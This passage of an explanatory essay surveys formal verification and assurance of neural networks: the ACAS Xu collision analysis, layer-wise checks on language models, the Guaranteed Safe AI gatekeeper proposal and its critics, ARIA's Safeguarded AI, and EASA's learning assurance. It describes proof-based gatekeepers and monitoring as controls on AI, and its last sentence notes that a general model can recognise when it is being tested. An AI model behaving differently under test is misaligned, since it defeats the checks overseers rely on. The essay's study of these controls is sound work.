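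No amount of testing could have covered every input in that range. But the proofs cover only what a network advises at one moment, whereas the system is meant to keep aircraft apart over a whole encounter. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks together with the motion of the two aircraft. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line, they found encounters that end in a collision. The prototype was therefore unsafe, although the earlier proofs were correct.

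Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017 and can now handle some image-recognition networks with millions of weights. They usually prove only modest properties of these networks, for example that no tiny change to the brightness of the pixels in one particular photograph would alter its label. That proof doesn't apply to other photographs.

Researchers still can't verify a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time in models with up to about two billion weights. They bound how far a simpler network can depart from the layer it imitates when someone replaces words with synonyms. By retraining an imitation of one GPT-2 layer to make it easier to verify, they cut the bound by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the twenty most active units were guaranteed to stay among the most active. Their method is a useful way to check an explanation, but they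 had to assume the range of signals reaching each layer because they couldn't yet calculate it from the start of the model.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to powerful AI systems. The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in the world model. The approach doesn't require understanding how the AI works, because a gatekeeper allows only actions that come with a proof.

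Suppose a neural network controls the heater in a chemical tank. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees a minute with the heater on and doesn't rise with it off. The specification requires the temperature to stay below 90 degrees. A switch reads the thermometer every minute and turns the heater off at 85 degrees or above, whatever the network outputs. The temperature therefore stays below 87 degrees, and we can show that the system meets the specification without knowing anything about the network.

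If the thermometer reads five degrees low, the tank can reach nearly 92 degrees. The proof is still valid, but it assumed an accurate thermometer. Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, arguing that a proof is always about symbols, and that the most feared harms from AI involve things nobody can model or measure accurately enough, such as human bodies and societies. A proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would need an accurate model of what the sequence does inside a person.

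Defenders of the approach reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the thermometer might be up to five degrees out, the engineer can set the switch to 82, and the tank will stay below 82 + 2 + 5, or 89 degrees. They add that engineers can monitor the real system and shut it down when it departs from the model. Both replies work for the tank. But engineers can allow only for errors that someone has thought of, and if the world model allows for too much uncertainty, hardly any useful action can be proved safe. Shutting the system down also can't prevent harm that happens before anyone notices the departure.

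Worden supports enclosing neural networks in this way but thinks most people picture the world model too narrowly. They usually describe a model of physics, but many of the harms people fear from AI come through other people. For example, a message can ruin someone without breaking any physical limit. He concludes that the model must cover how people think and deal with one another, and that engineers must build it with methods they can analyse, because a neural network in that role would need its own safety case. No existing model of human society is adequate for this purpose.

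Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed around this proposal. The plan was to try the approach in limited settings such as electricity grids and supply chains. Late in 2025 the agency shifted its emphasis from building one particular gatekeeper to general tools for writing specifications and checking proofs.

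The change makes sense because AI systems have now written long machine-checked proofs, including those for the Navier–Stokes equations, so the verifier may turn out to be the easiest of the three parts. Better provers don't help anyone decide whether a specification rules out the right things. The approach looks promising for software but much weaker for an agent that sends emails, because a program's surroundings are mostly other programs, which people can describe exactly.

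### What aviation regulators ask of a neural network

Aviation regulators have had to decide whether to accept neural networks. Their usual method for software depends on tracing each requirement to the lines of code that meet it, and each line back to a requirement. This doesn't work for a trained network, because its individual weights don't correspond to particular requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a replacement called *learning assurance*. Its guidance, which it revised in 2024, controls the process that produces the network. Suppose a company wants to use a camera and a neural network to find the runway as an aircraft approaches. Under learning assurance, it would have to:

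- define the conditions in which the network may operate, such as the weather, the types of runway and the angles of approach;
- show that its training data cover those conditions, and keep separate data for testing;
- estimate how much worse the network will do on new images than on the training images, and test it with disturbed ones;
- check the network again after installing it on the aircraft's own computer;
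- monitor it in use, and detect when conditions fall outside the limits.

EASA also asks for explainability. Pilots need clear and timely information about what the system is doing and how far to rely on it. Engineers and investigators need records and methods for finding out why it went wrong. Most of this doesn't require a theory of the network, and a company doesn't have to explain how the weights produce each answer.

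EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 the two work as a team, and at level 3 the AI acts with little or no human supervision. The 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels. In November 2025 EASA put forward its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, with comments due by February 2026. A further proposal was to apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

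Engineers from industry and regulators have been writing a more detailed standard since 2019, through the American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE. The joint document, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft when EASA made its 2025 proposal. It concentrates on networks that finish learning before they enter service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety makes the same distinction, between "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed, and "learning" AI, which changes in use. The roadmap recommends starting with uses where failure would do little harm and expanding from there with experience.

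Regulators accept a controlled process, limits on use and monitoring in place of an explanation of the network. They already treat ordinary software similarly, and Littlewood and Strigini noticed that there was little evidence of how much good procedures help there. The same weakness applies to networks, though the rest of the aircraft can partly make up for it. A simple program can compare where the network places the runway with the satellite position, and the pilot can ignore both and land by eye. If the network fails, the safety case then depends on parts that engineers understand.

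Very little of this would transfer to a general-purpose model. An aircraft maker can list the runways, weather and angles for which it wants approval. A chatbot's developer can't list everything users will ask for, so it can't show that its data cover those requests or detect when a request falls outside them. Learning assurance also assumes that a network processes a test image like any other, which is safe to assume of a runway detector but not of a model that can recognise when it is being tested.
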